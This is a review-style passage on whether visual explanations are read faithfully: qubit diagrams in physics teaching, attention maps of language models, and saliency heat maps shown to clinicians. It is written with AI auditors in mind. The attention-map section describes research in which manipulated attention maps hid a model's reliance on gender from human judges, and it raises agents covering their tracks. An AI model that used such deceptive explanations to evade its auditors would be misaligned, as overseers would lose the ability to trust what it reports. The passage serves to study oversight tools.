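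Qerimi and colleagues worried that students would nevertheless take the photon for a small sphere. They asked 21 experts to rate the Bloch sphere and three alternatives. The experts worked in four countries and had all taught quantum physics, though ten of them were still doctoral students. After reading a short guide to each diagram, they judged how far it might lead a student to make each of four statements. One was "Based on the representation, I imagine the quantum object as a small sphere." Another was that a measurement only confirms what was already fixed. The experts disagreed too much about a third, on what happens at a beam splitter, so Qerimi and colleagues dropped it. The fourth, that entanglement needs at least two qubits, is correct. (Entangled qubits have a joint state that nobody can describe one qubit at a time.)

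The average scores ran from 1 for very prone to misunderstanding to 5 for least prone:

| Diagram | Appearance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Circle Notation | a flat circle for each basic state, with an inner circle for the size of the amplitude and a line for its phase | 4.24 |
| Qake, or qubit cake model | a coloured pie chart | 3.82 |
| Bloch sphere | a globe with an arrow | 3.61 |
| Quantum Bead | a ball shaded from red to green | 3.20 |

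The two diagrams that look like balls came last, which would fit with their shape misleading people. But the scores combine the three remaining statements, including the correct one, and Qerimi and colleagues do not give separate averages for the small sphere. Shape also cannot be the whole explanation, because the experts rated the Circle Notation significantly better than the Qake, which is just as flat.

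Experts can be wrong about what confuses beginners, and the same group later tested two of the diagrams on pupils. In *Comparing Visual Qubit Representations in Quantum Education* (2025), Qerimi, Malone and colleagues randomly assigned 149 secondary school pupils in Bavaria to a lesson with either the Bloch sphere or the Quantum Bead, using the same text for both groups. The analysis excluded three pupils with suspected red-green colour blindness, leaving 71 with the sphere and 75 with the Bead.

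Qerimi and colleagues had predicted that pupils would learn more with the sphere. Both groups improved, but their scores after the lesson did not differ significantly. After adjusting for prior knowledge, the estimated difference was 0.08 points in favour of the Bead, with a standard error of 0.22, so the study could have missed a real difference of almost half a point in either direction. When 98 of the pupils took the test again one to two weeks later, those taught with the sphere averaged 3.49 and those taught with the Bead averaged 3.44.

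The pupils with the sphere worked faster on four short tasks that required reading the diagram, averaging 11.4 seconds compared with 18.2 seconds for those with the Bead, and the two groups were about equally accurate. The difference in speed is understandable, because a pupil finds a probability on the sphere by looking at how high the arrow reaches, whereas a pupil with the Bead has to judge the colour at the top of the ball and compare it with a separate colour bar. Qerimi and colleagues left out a fifth task, on phase, because the groups did not differ on it. This makes the sphere's advantage look more general than it was, though a gap of almost seven seconds is too large to result from that omission alone.

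Qerimi and colleagues see the pupils' faster work as support for the experts, who had rated the sphere higher for showing phase and amplitude. But the experts had rated each diagram in 16 categories, which gave so many predictions that at least one was likely to match whatever the pupils did. The experts' prediction about misunderstanding remains untested, because Qerimi and colleagues did not report whether pupils came to think of a photon as a small sphere and had no comparison group without a picture. The Bloch sphere matches the mathematics and its shape suggests a ball, but neither study shows that readers thought it depicted an actual ball.

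A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could teach one group with the sphere, one with the Circle Notation and one with text alone, then ask everyone to draw a photon and predict what it does in an interferometer. Without such a test, a panel's opinion about which picture will mislead people is only a hypothesis. The same applies to AI developers who choose a display for auditors by asking colleagues which one looks clearest.

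### When a quantum picture helps

The case for drawing qubits is stronger when there are several of them, because the formulas soon become long. Three qubits have eight basic states, from |000⟩ to |111⟩, each with its own amplitude. In *Visualization Enhances Problem Solving in multi-Qubit Systems* (2025), Bley, Rexigel and colleagues tested whether a diagram helps people apply the Hadamard gate, a common operation in quantum computing. It replaces a pair of amplitudes a and b with

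(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2.

To apply the gate to the middle qubit, a solver has to pair the states that differ only in the middle digit: 000 with 010, 001 with 011, 100 with 110, and 101 with 111. In a written formula, these partners are scattered among eight terms. Bley and colleagues used a version of Circle Notation that gives each qubit its own direction in space, so the eight circles are at the corners of a cube. Each of four parallel edges then joins one pair, and the solver can see all the pairs at once.

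The main analysis covered 31 people with at most two years' experience of quantum physics. They first watched a video about the notation and practised reading it. Each then answered six multiple-choice questions with formulas alone and six with formulas and diagrams, and half started with the diagrams. Their average accuracy was 43 per cent without diagrams and 53 per cent with them, a small but statistically significant gain. With diagrams, they also found the questions easier and felt they wasted less effort on the way the questions were presented. When diagrams were available, they spent about 82 per cent of their viewing time on them.

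Some people did poorly even with the diagrams. Ten scored below the level of pure guessing, the same number as without them. The scoring was strict, since an answer counted as wrong if the participant admitted to guessing. People who looked back and forth most often between formulas and diagrams tended to gain less, perhaps because they were still working out how to read the notation, but this was not significant after Bley and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Participants could also see the diagrams while they answered, so the experiment shows that the diagrams helped them solve problems, but not whether anyone understood the formulas better afterwards.

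An extra picture can also make students work harder without any measurable benefit. In *Learning quantum properties with informationally redundant external representations* (2025), Rexigel, Qerimi and colleagues taught 113 university students about a photon in an interferometer. Everyone got a text with an illustration, and some also got equations, a Bloch sphere or both, which repeated information from the text. None of the additions improved scores. Students with the added sphere shifted their gaze between parts of the page about 108 times on average, compared with 61 for those with only the text and illustration. Students with both additions also found the material harder. Poor knowledge of the diagram does not seem to be the reason, because 71 per cent of the tested students in the groups with a sphere had earned full marks on a test of reading the notations.

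The cube of circles gave solvers in Bley's study a quicker way to find the pairs they needed, whereas the sphere in Rexigel and colleagues' lesson repeated information the students could already read in the text.

Experience may also matter. Education researchers have found that material which helps beginners can slow down people who no longer need it, an effect they call expertise reversal. To keep this effect from distorting their results, Bley and colleagues excluded the more experienced of their 42 participants from the analysis. That left too few experienced people to determine how the diagrams affected them. Professional AI auditors are probably more like the excluded participants than the beginners who benefited.

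## Attention maps of language models

An attention map uses colours to display a language model's attention weights, which are numbers the model computes for each pair of tokens in a text. The map can therefore be an exact record of one part of the computation. What the colours mean for the model's output is much less clear, and researchers have argued about it since 2019.

### How attention works

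Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, components called attention heads mix information from other tokens into a token's list of numbers, or vector. A head first multiplies every token's vector by three tables of trained weights, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, and then combines their values. The score of token j for token i is

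sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where q and k are the query and the key, d is the number of entries in each, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + …).

The head's output for token i is a weighted sum,

yᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + …,

where v is a token's value vector after one last multiplication by trained weights.

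Suppose a head is updating the word "deleted" and can draw on three earlier tokens:

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 2.77 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "log" | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| "the" | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The comma has more than five times the weight of "log", but "log" adds almost four times as much to the output because its value vector is 20 times as long. (Direction matters too, since vectors that point opposite ways cancel out.)

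An attention map shows only the attention weights, in a square grid with the text along both sides. The cell in row i and column j shows how much weight token i gives to token j. Some maps have recognisable patterns. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes heads that mostly link neighbouring words, heads that link verbs to their subjects, and heads in which nearly every token gives weight to the same token. Software often shows a single row instead, by shading the words of the text.

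The bright cell is the obvious candidate for what Elby calls the compelling visual attribute, and a literal reader will take a bright word for an important one. The name "attention" makes this misreading more likely. A person who pays attention to a word is thinking about it, so "the model attends to this word" sounds like a report of what the model was thinking about. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), part of the maps' early appeal to researchers was that they resembled the way people read.

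### Bright cells that carry little information

Many attention heads in BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole text at once, give a large weight to the marker that separates one passage from the next. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through BERT and measured the length of each weighted vector as well as its weight. Separators, commas and full stops had large weights but contributed little. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, where −1 would mean that larger weights always went with shorter vectors.

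For ordinary words the same correlation was only −0.06, so their weights and lengths did not systematically cancel out. Lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average, a much smaller spread than in the table above. But common words had shorter vectors than rare ones and received about the same weights. A map of weights therefore does not show that BERT draws less information from common words.

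Larger models have a similar pattern at the start of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that heads in every layer give the first token a large weight, sometimes 20 to 50 per cent of the total, even when that token is a marker with no meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so even when nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its weight has to go somewhere. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that in a model that reads from left to right, every later token can draw on the first one, so it is always available.

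If the opening token of a 100-token text is an attention sink with a weight of 0.50, the other tokens have an average weight of about 0.005 each. If the software scales its colours to the largest weight, the map will show one bright column and little else. An overseer could conclude that the model is relying too heavily on the opening word, or that it has ignored the user's instructions.

Sinks seem to be useful to the model. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that they keep the tokens' vectors from blending together too much, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the text. Sinks are also stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, so the problem is probably worst in the systems that most need oversight. Experienced readers who learn to ignore the bright column could also be misled, because *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis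 arguing that the sink holds information about the whole input and influences what the model writes.

### The dispute of 2019

By 2019, many papers had presented attention maps as explanations of a model's decisions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether this was justified. Most of their models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and carries information forward, with one attention layer near the end. The tasks included judging film reviews and recognising diabetes from hospital notes.

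Their first test compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if the word's input changed slightly. The other was how much the output changed when the word was deleted. On film reviews, the rank correlation with attention averaged about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for deletion, where 1 means identical rankings. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65.

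For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, the original map highlighted "waste", which seems a sensible reason for the rating. They found another set of weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same score. Even shuffling the weights at random typically moved that score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could often find such alternatives, but changing the weights did change the prediction for the notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words revealed the diagnosis. They argued that if two different maps fit the same output, neither can establish which word was responsible.

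Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a model's largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They did the same with a weight chosen at random. Some of their models assigned weights to whole sentences, often ten or fewer per document. For at least 84 per cent of documents in each of four collections of texts, neither change altered the decision. This alone is weak evidence against using attention to explain decisions, since a question about football may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

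In a further test, Serrano and Smith removed items from the largest attention weight downwards until the model's decision changed, then did the same in order of gradient. If the weights rank importance well, few removals should be needed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for their simpler network, and it suggests why the maps mislead. By the time a head assigns its weights, the vector labelled "was" may contain a good deal of information from "waste", but the map shows the weight as if it applied to "was" alone.

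In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one text at a time, separately from the network that normally computes them. They argued that many sets of weights would naturally give the same result, because an average film review had 179 words and the output was a single number. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

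They proposed four tests:

- **Equal weights.** They gave every word the same weight. On one set of news articles, the model's accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention made almost no difference there, so such tasks cannot settle the dispute.
- **Repeated training.** They trained the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the maps differ by chance. For some hospital notes they differed a lot.
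- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the trained weights to a simple network that saw each word on its own. On film reviews it scored 0.905, compared with 0.863 for equal weights and 0.888 for weights it learned itself.
- **A trained rival.** They trained a whole new model to make the same predictions with attention as different as possible. This worked, though the maps differed less than Jain and Wallace's. On film reviews, the rival's weights were poor guides for the simple network, which scored only 0.700 with them.

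"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" conflict less in their results than in their titles. In the second paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model can reach nearly the same predictions with a quite different attention map, and said that this should give pause to anyone seeking one faithful explanation. They also gave good evidence that trained attention weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but a word can be useful for the task without being what this particular model relied on. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether an explanation has to be the only one that fits. A developer looking for ideas can accept several explanations, but an auditor who has to determine whether an agent was hiding evidence cannot, because "it was tidying a folder" and "it was covering its tracks" might both fit.

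*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned why anyone would use attention to find out which words mattered, when other methods compute exactly that. The dispute over attention concerned models that sort texts into categories. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that researchers had mostly left out models that write text.

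### When attention patterns are informative

A model that writes text has far more attention weights to look at. One small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so a single text produces 672 maps. Many displays average the heads, but *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that the average is an unreliable guide to which words influenced the output. The paper's method deletes parts of many texts, measures the effects, and learns from them how much to rely on each head. The resulting scores were about as accurate as those from methods that need many deletions for every new text, and took much less computation. Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, but a viewer cannot tell which heads to trust by looking at the maps.

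A pattern's shape may be more informative than its brightness. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) compared maps from real input with maps from random noise. Square blocks along the diagonal appeared only with real input, so they may mark heads that are doing meaningful work, but they don't show what that work is. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* recommends treating a map as a source of hypotheses and testing them by switching heads off. An auditor who sees a bright link from "deleted" to "before the review" could similarly have the developers remove that phrase, rerun the agent and check whether it still deletes the file.

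### What people make of attention maps

Researchers have argued about this misreading far more than they have measured it. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) ran one of the few direct tests, in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*. They used a transformer that answers questions about photographs, and displayed its attention weights as a heat map over the image. Online workers saw a photograph and a question, and earned a bonus for correctly predicting whether the system would answer correctly. Those without a map were right 57.18 per cent of the time, and those with one 56.87 per cent. Each group made about 3,000 predictions, so the difference is well within chance and the maps did not help.

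Workers more often expected a correct answer when the map highlighted the places people look at to answer the question. But the maps matched those places almost equally well whether the system was right (a correlation of 0.32) or wrong (0.31). For instance, the system could highlight the truck when asked what kind of truck was in a picture, and still call a dump truck a pickup. Workers apparently took a map that highlighted the right place as a sign that the answer would be correct. But this evidence comes from comparing different questions, and an easy question might produce both a sensible map and a confident worker. A second map, which marked areas where the system was likely to go wrong, raised workers' overall accuracy to about 60 per cent when shown with an improved attention map. In one version, workers recognised 60 per cent of the system's failures, up from 49 per cent without any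 maps, but they recognised fewer of its successes.

Other experiments tested whether highlighting words helps people do the model's task. Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol*, had 100 employees of a data science firm sort film texts into two categories. The shading of each word was based on attention, one of two standard explanation methods, or random numbers. When people judged whether reviews were positive, they were 96.1 per cent accurate with attention and 95.2 per cent with random shading. With attention, they were also slightly faster at this task but slightly slower at telling horror films from comedies. *The Explanation Game* (2020) tested a harder task, in which two people guessed a text's category from a jumble of selected words. They did better with the words that had the largest attention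 weights than with those that had the largest gradients.

These results fit Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that attention picks out words useful for the task, but they show little about whether people understood the model. Bhan and colleagues used only texts that the model had classified correctly, so nobody could have been misled by a convincing map for a wrong answer. A better test is how well people can predict a model's output on new examples, which *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) calls simulatability.

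Specialists don't necessarily find the maps convincing. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to classify 200 research articles each by type of study, using a model's prediction and attention weights. The study measured only how helpful the maps seemed, not how accurately the experts read them. The experts rated the highlighted words at around 3 out of 5 at best, whereas the model's probability averaged above 4. The low ratings may have been justified, because the display averaged all the attention heads in the last layer. The experts also found shading more helpful than bars under the words, though bars show a quantity more precisely. In Schuff and colleagues' experiment, bar charts had removed the distortion caused by word length, so the display people prefer may not be the one they read most accurately.

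Akula and Zhu (2022) ran experiments to learn whether attention maps increase people's trust in models and reliance on them. They concluded, in the words of their title, that *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. More trust helps an overseer only if the model deserves it.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports the most troubling result for auditors. Three graduate students judged whether gender had influenced a model's guesses about people's occupations. All the models relied on gender, but the students answered yes for 66 per cent of the guesses when they saw ordinary attention maps and for none when they saw altered ones. They took the absence of colour on words such as "she" to mean that the model had not used them. The students agreed almost perfectly with one another, but three people are too few to show how often auditors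 would make this mistake.

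## Heat maps over images and the clinicians who read them

Diagnostic software can display a chest X-ray with the word "pneumonia" beside it and a red patch over part of one lung. The patch is a saliency heat map, a coloured overlay that shows how much each pixel matters to the model's output. The software can show as much confidence in a wrong answer as in a right one, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes heat maps as the usual response to this problem. Developers assume that a reader will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Researchers have tested this assumption on hundreds of clinicians, often by deliberately giving them wrong answers, so there is far more evidence about how people read heat maps than about how they read attention maps.

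### How software computes the colours

An image model turns pixel values into a score for each possible diagnosis. The simplest heat map colours each pixel by its gradient, the measure of sensitivity that Jain and Wallace used for words. In symbols, pixel i gets the value

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ,

where S is the score for the diagnosis and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. The software finds all the gradients in a single pass backwards through the network. It often ignores their signs and colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

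Sensitivity is not the same as contribution. Imagine a model with only two pixels and the formula f = 3a + b, where a = 0 and b = 5. The output is 5, and all of it comes from b. But raising a by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.3, and raising b by 0.1 would raise it by only 0.1. The gradient map therefore highlights a, a black pixel that contributed nothing. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value:

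| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Gradient × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| b | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Both maps are correct, but the first shows what would change the output and the second shows what the output consists of. A clinician who sees a red patch without a legend cannot tell which of these the patch represents.

Grad-CAM, a method that developers often use for medical images, produces a coarser map. It works on convolutional networks, in which each channel slides a small filter across the image and produces a grid of activations that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last convolutional layer. For each channel k it averages the gradients of the score over the grid's Z cells,

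αₖ = (1/Z) × (sum of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all cells),

where Aₖ is the channel's grid. It then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its α, and replaces anything below zero with zero:

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …).

Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 in the top left cell and an α of 0.5, and another has an activation of 6 in the bottom right cell and an α of −1. The sum is 2 at the top left and −6 at the bottom right. The map shows negative sums as 0, so the bottom right looks as blank as an area with no influence, even though it counted heavily against the diagnosis. Someone who takes the blank to mean "not used" makes the same mistake as the graduate students in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment.

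Finally, the software stretches the small grid over the whole image. In one widely used network, the grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so a soft red patch over a lung may be a single enlarged cell. The rounded shape comes from the stretching and does not mean the model has outlined anything.

### Where the model "looks"

It is easy to assume from a heat map that the model saw the highlighted object and reasoned about it as a person would. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review of software that predicts which patients will be hard to intubate, comes close to recommending this interpretation. It presents Grad-CAM heat maps as the answer to "where is the model looking" and concludes that a model "is behaving credibly" when the map covers the parts of the jaw and neck that an experienced clinician would check.

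A heat map that highlights the background of an image is a good reason for concern, but one that highlights the right place doesn't show what the model responded to there. The model might have recognised a lesion in the lung, or it might have responded to some other property of the same pixels, such as the graininess of a particular scanner's images. Radiologists seem to run into this limit in practice. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that judges how far a cancer has spread, image maps helped radiologists check individual lesions but not the logic the software used to assign a stage.

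Clinicians do not automatically trust a model whose reasons match their own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that, when clinician and AI had reached the same diagnosis, trust rose with the overlap between their stated reasons, but the correlation was only 0.087 (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.15). In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained of "very broad and generic" highlights that often missed the relevant anatomy. Five distrusted the model completely and the other two leaned towards distrust. Their distrust may have been sensible, but it also assumes that the map shows which parts of the image the model used, and a crude drawing method can produce a blurry map even when the model is good.

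### Scrambling the network

Before 2018, researchers often judged heat map methods by how convincing the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the model has learned. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down, until no trained weights remained. They redrew the maps after each step. A map that depends on what the model has learned should change substantially.

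Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the network was randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map from a completely random network as from the trained one. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. For some other methods, including the gradient multiplied by the pixel value, randomizing the top layers was enough to thoroughly shuffle the positive and negative scores, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the original photograph after several more steps of randomization.

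In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training images but could only guess at new ones. For a network like this, the heat-map method Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. If a medical heat map stayed the same after the network was retrained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

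Outlines can appear in a heat map for reasons that have little to do with training. When a method multiplies its scores by pixel values, a black background gets zero under any model, so a white digit on black always shows up as a digit. Adebayo and colleagues found another reason in a single-layer network with a 3-by-3-pixel filter. The gradient at a pixel in this network depends only on which nearby units are switched on. Across an evenly coloured area the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient stays constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model.

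Elby listed edges among the features most likely to catch the eye first. In the maps that failed the test, the outline probably persuaded people that the model had recognised the object, but the outline came mostly from the photograph.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the images used. If a photograph contains one object, an informative map and an uninformative one may both highlight it. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Developers of new methods still use the original test, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but passing it is weak evidence that a map is reliable. The gradient map of f = 3a + b passes because new weights would produce a new map, yet it highlights a pixel that contributed nothing.

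### Finding a faulty model from its maps

Adebayo and other colleagues later tested whether people can use heat maps to catch a bad model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people looked at the predictions and heat maps of models that identify dog breeds, and rated whether each model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some models had faults, such as wrong labels in the training data or a top layer of random weights. People rejected these models mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps.

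The maps mattered more for a model that relied on a misleading cue in its training pictures. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected area. The median rating fell to 2 with two kinds of map and stayed at 3 with the third. Some participants still recommended the model, so people could notice the problem without acting on it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, repeated the exercise with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. Only some participants were warned that the model might rely on irrelevant cues. The heat maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. Other participants saw scores for how much the model depended on named concepts, or no explanation. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5,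 were:

| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Heat maps had some value, since they lowered the faulty model's rating by one point compared with no explanation. But that lowered it only to 3, the middle of the scale, and nobody would withdraw a product because of a middling rating. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores typically rejected the faulty model.

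The maps also raised false alarms. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto some hand X-rays and compared a model that relied on the tag with one that ignored it. They scored how closely each model's map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. With plain gradients, the model that relied on the tag scored 0.65 and the one that ignored it scored 0.56. In the same test on dog photographs, the model that relied on the tag scored lower, at 0.71 compared with 0.76. An inspector who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model relied on it. When the cue was a blurred background, which has no outline to highlight, the maps could not reliably reveal it.

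Heat maps have nevertheless helped researchers find real faults. DeGrave and colleagues examined models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* recounts that the models relied on side markers, annotations and image borders instead of signs of disease in the lungs. According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, the team used saliency maps along with a second technique based on generative models. A clinician with only one patient's X-ray and one heat map has no second technique to check the map against.

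### Over-reliance and misreading

A clinician may follow an AI system's wrong answer without misreading its heat map, because people tend to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

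Researchers can measure over-reliance by giving readers wrong answers from the AI and counting how many they follow. To learn whether a heat map increases or reduces over-reliance, they also need a group that sees the AI's answers without the map. This comparison would still not show whether anyone had misread the map. To find that out, researchers would have to ask readers what the colours mean, or swap in a meaningless map and see whether readers behave differently.

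Jabbour and colleagues met the first two of these conditions in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI, then six with it. A standard model provided the answers for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model did so for the other three. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations with the AI's answers and 231 to see the answers alone.

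Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate (95 per cent interval 68.3 to 77.8). With it, their accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Answer alone | Answer with image explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The 11.3-point loss among clinicians who saw no explanation came from over-reliance on the AI's answer, since they had no heat map to misread. Explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points, but the interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have prevented more than half of the loss or none of it.

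The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these maps plainly highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which is the warning that developers hope for. Diagnostic accuracy alone is not enough to determine why this didn't help more. Some clinicians may have ignored the maps, while others may have seen the highlighted bone and assumed that the AI had found a connection they didn't know about. That would be the kind of misreading that the comparison with physics students suggests.

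### Boxes that speed up agreement

The look of an explanation can change how quickly doctors agree with it. Prinster and colleagues (2024), writing in *Radiology*, tested 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from an AI assistant, which was correct for six cases and wrong for two. One group saw boxes drawn around the suspicious areas. The other saw the X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. The assistant did not exist, and three radiologists had made both kinds of explanation by hand. The share of correct diagnoses was:

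| Advice | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the difference was not significant, and the sample was small. A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent gives a range for the effect of the boxes from 11 points worse to 6 points better than the examples. In one case, all 75 doctors who saw a box around a dislocated joint gave the correct diagnosis, compared with 3 of the 23 who saw a box with a wrong diagnosis for the same patient.

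Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", or reliance without checking, by combining how far doctors sided with the advice and how fast they did so. Doctors showed more simple trust when the advice came with boxes, both when it was correct and when it was wrong. Yet they did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful. Like Chen's students, who gave two very different animations nearly the same marks for quality, the doctors seem not to have noticed how the picture affected them.

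No network produced the boxes, so the experiment isolates the effect of a picture's appearance from its faithfulness. But no group received advice without boxes, so the experiment cannot show that boxes increase over-reliance compared with no picture. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises the study as showing that radiologists became more accurate with this type of explanation, but omits that the benefit appeared only when the advice was correct. The same paper cites Gaube and colleagues (2023), who found that less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and that experts did not gain significantly.

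### Newer trials

Few of the newer trials can separate the effect of the heat map from the effect of the AI's diagnosis. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared several explanation formats and found that physicians made the most false diagnoses with heat maps. Even with the best format, a box on the image plus a written report, 32 per cent of the diagnoses were false and another 20 per cent partly false. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per format, so a few unusually hard images could have affected the ranking.

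A study of 35 neurosurgeons is better suited to the question. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that they read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent to 87.7 with the prediction and 88.5 with the map added, so nearly all the benefit came from the prediction. The increase after adding the map was not statistically significant, and because the map always came last, a further look at the scan could explain a gain of that size.

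Some evidence suggests that explanations can make clinicians more doubtful when an AI is wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces and rated their confidence before and after seeing the AI's answer. When the answer was wrong, confidence fell by an average of 0.056 with the answer alone and 0.154 with an explanation. When the answer was right, confidence rose by 0.296 with the answer alone and 0.409 with an explanation. An overseer would want this pattern, but the standard errors were too large to rely on it.

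Some of the most encouraging results come from studies that could not have revealed harm. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy, but all the advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians agree with it more would have looked like an improvement. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists went from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent accuracy with Grad-CAM, but they had already read the same 912 images without the maps.

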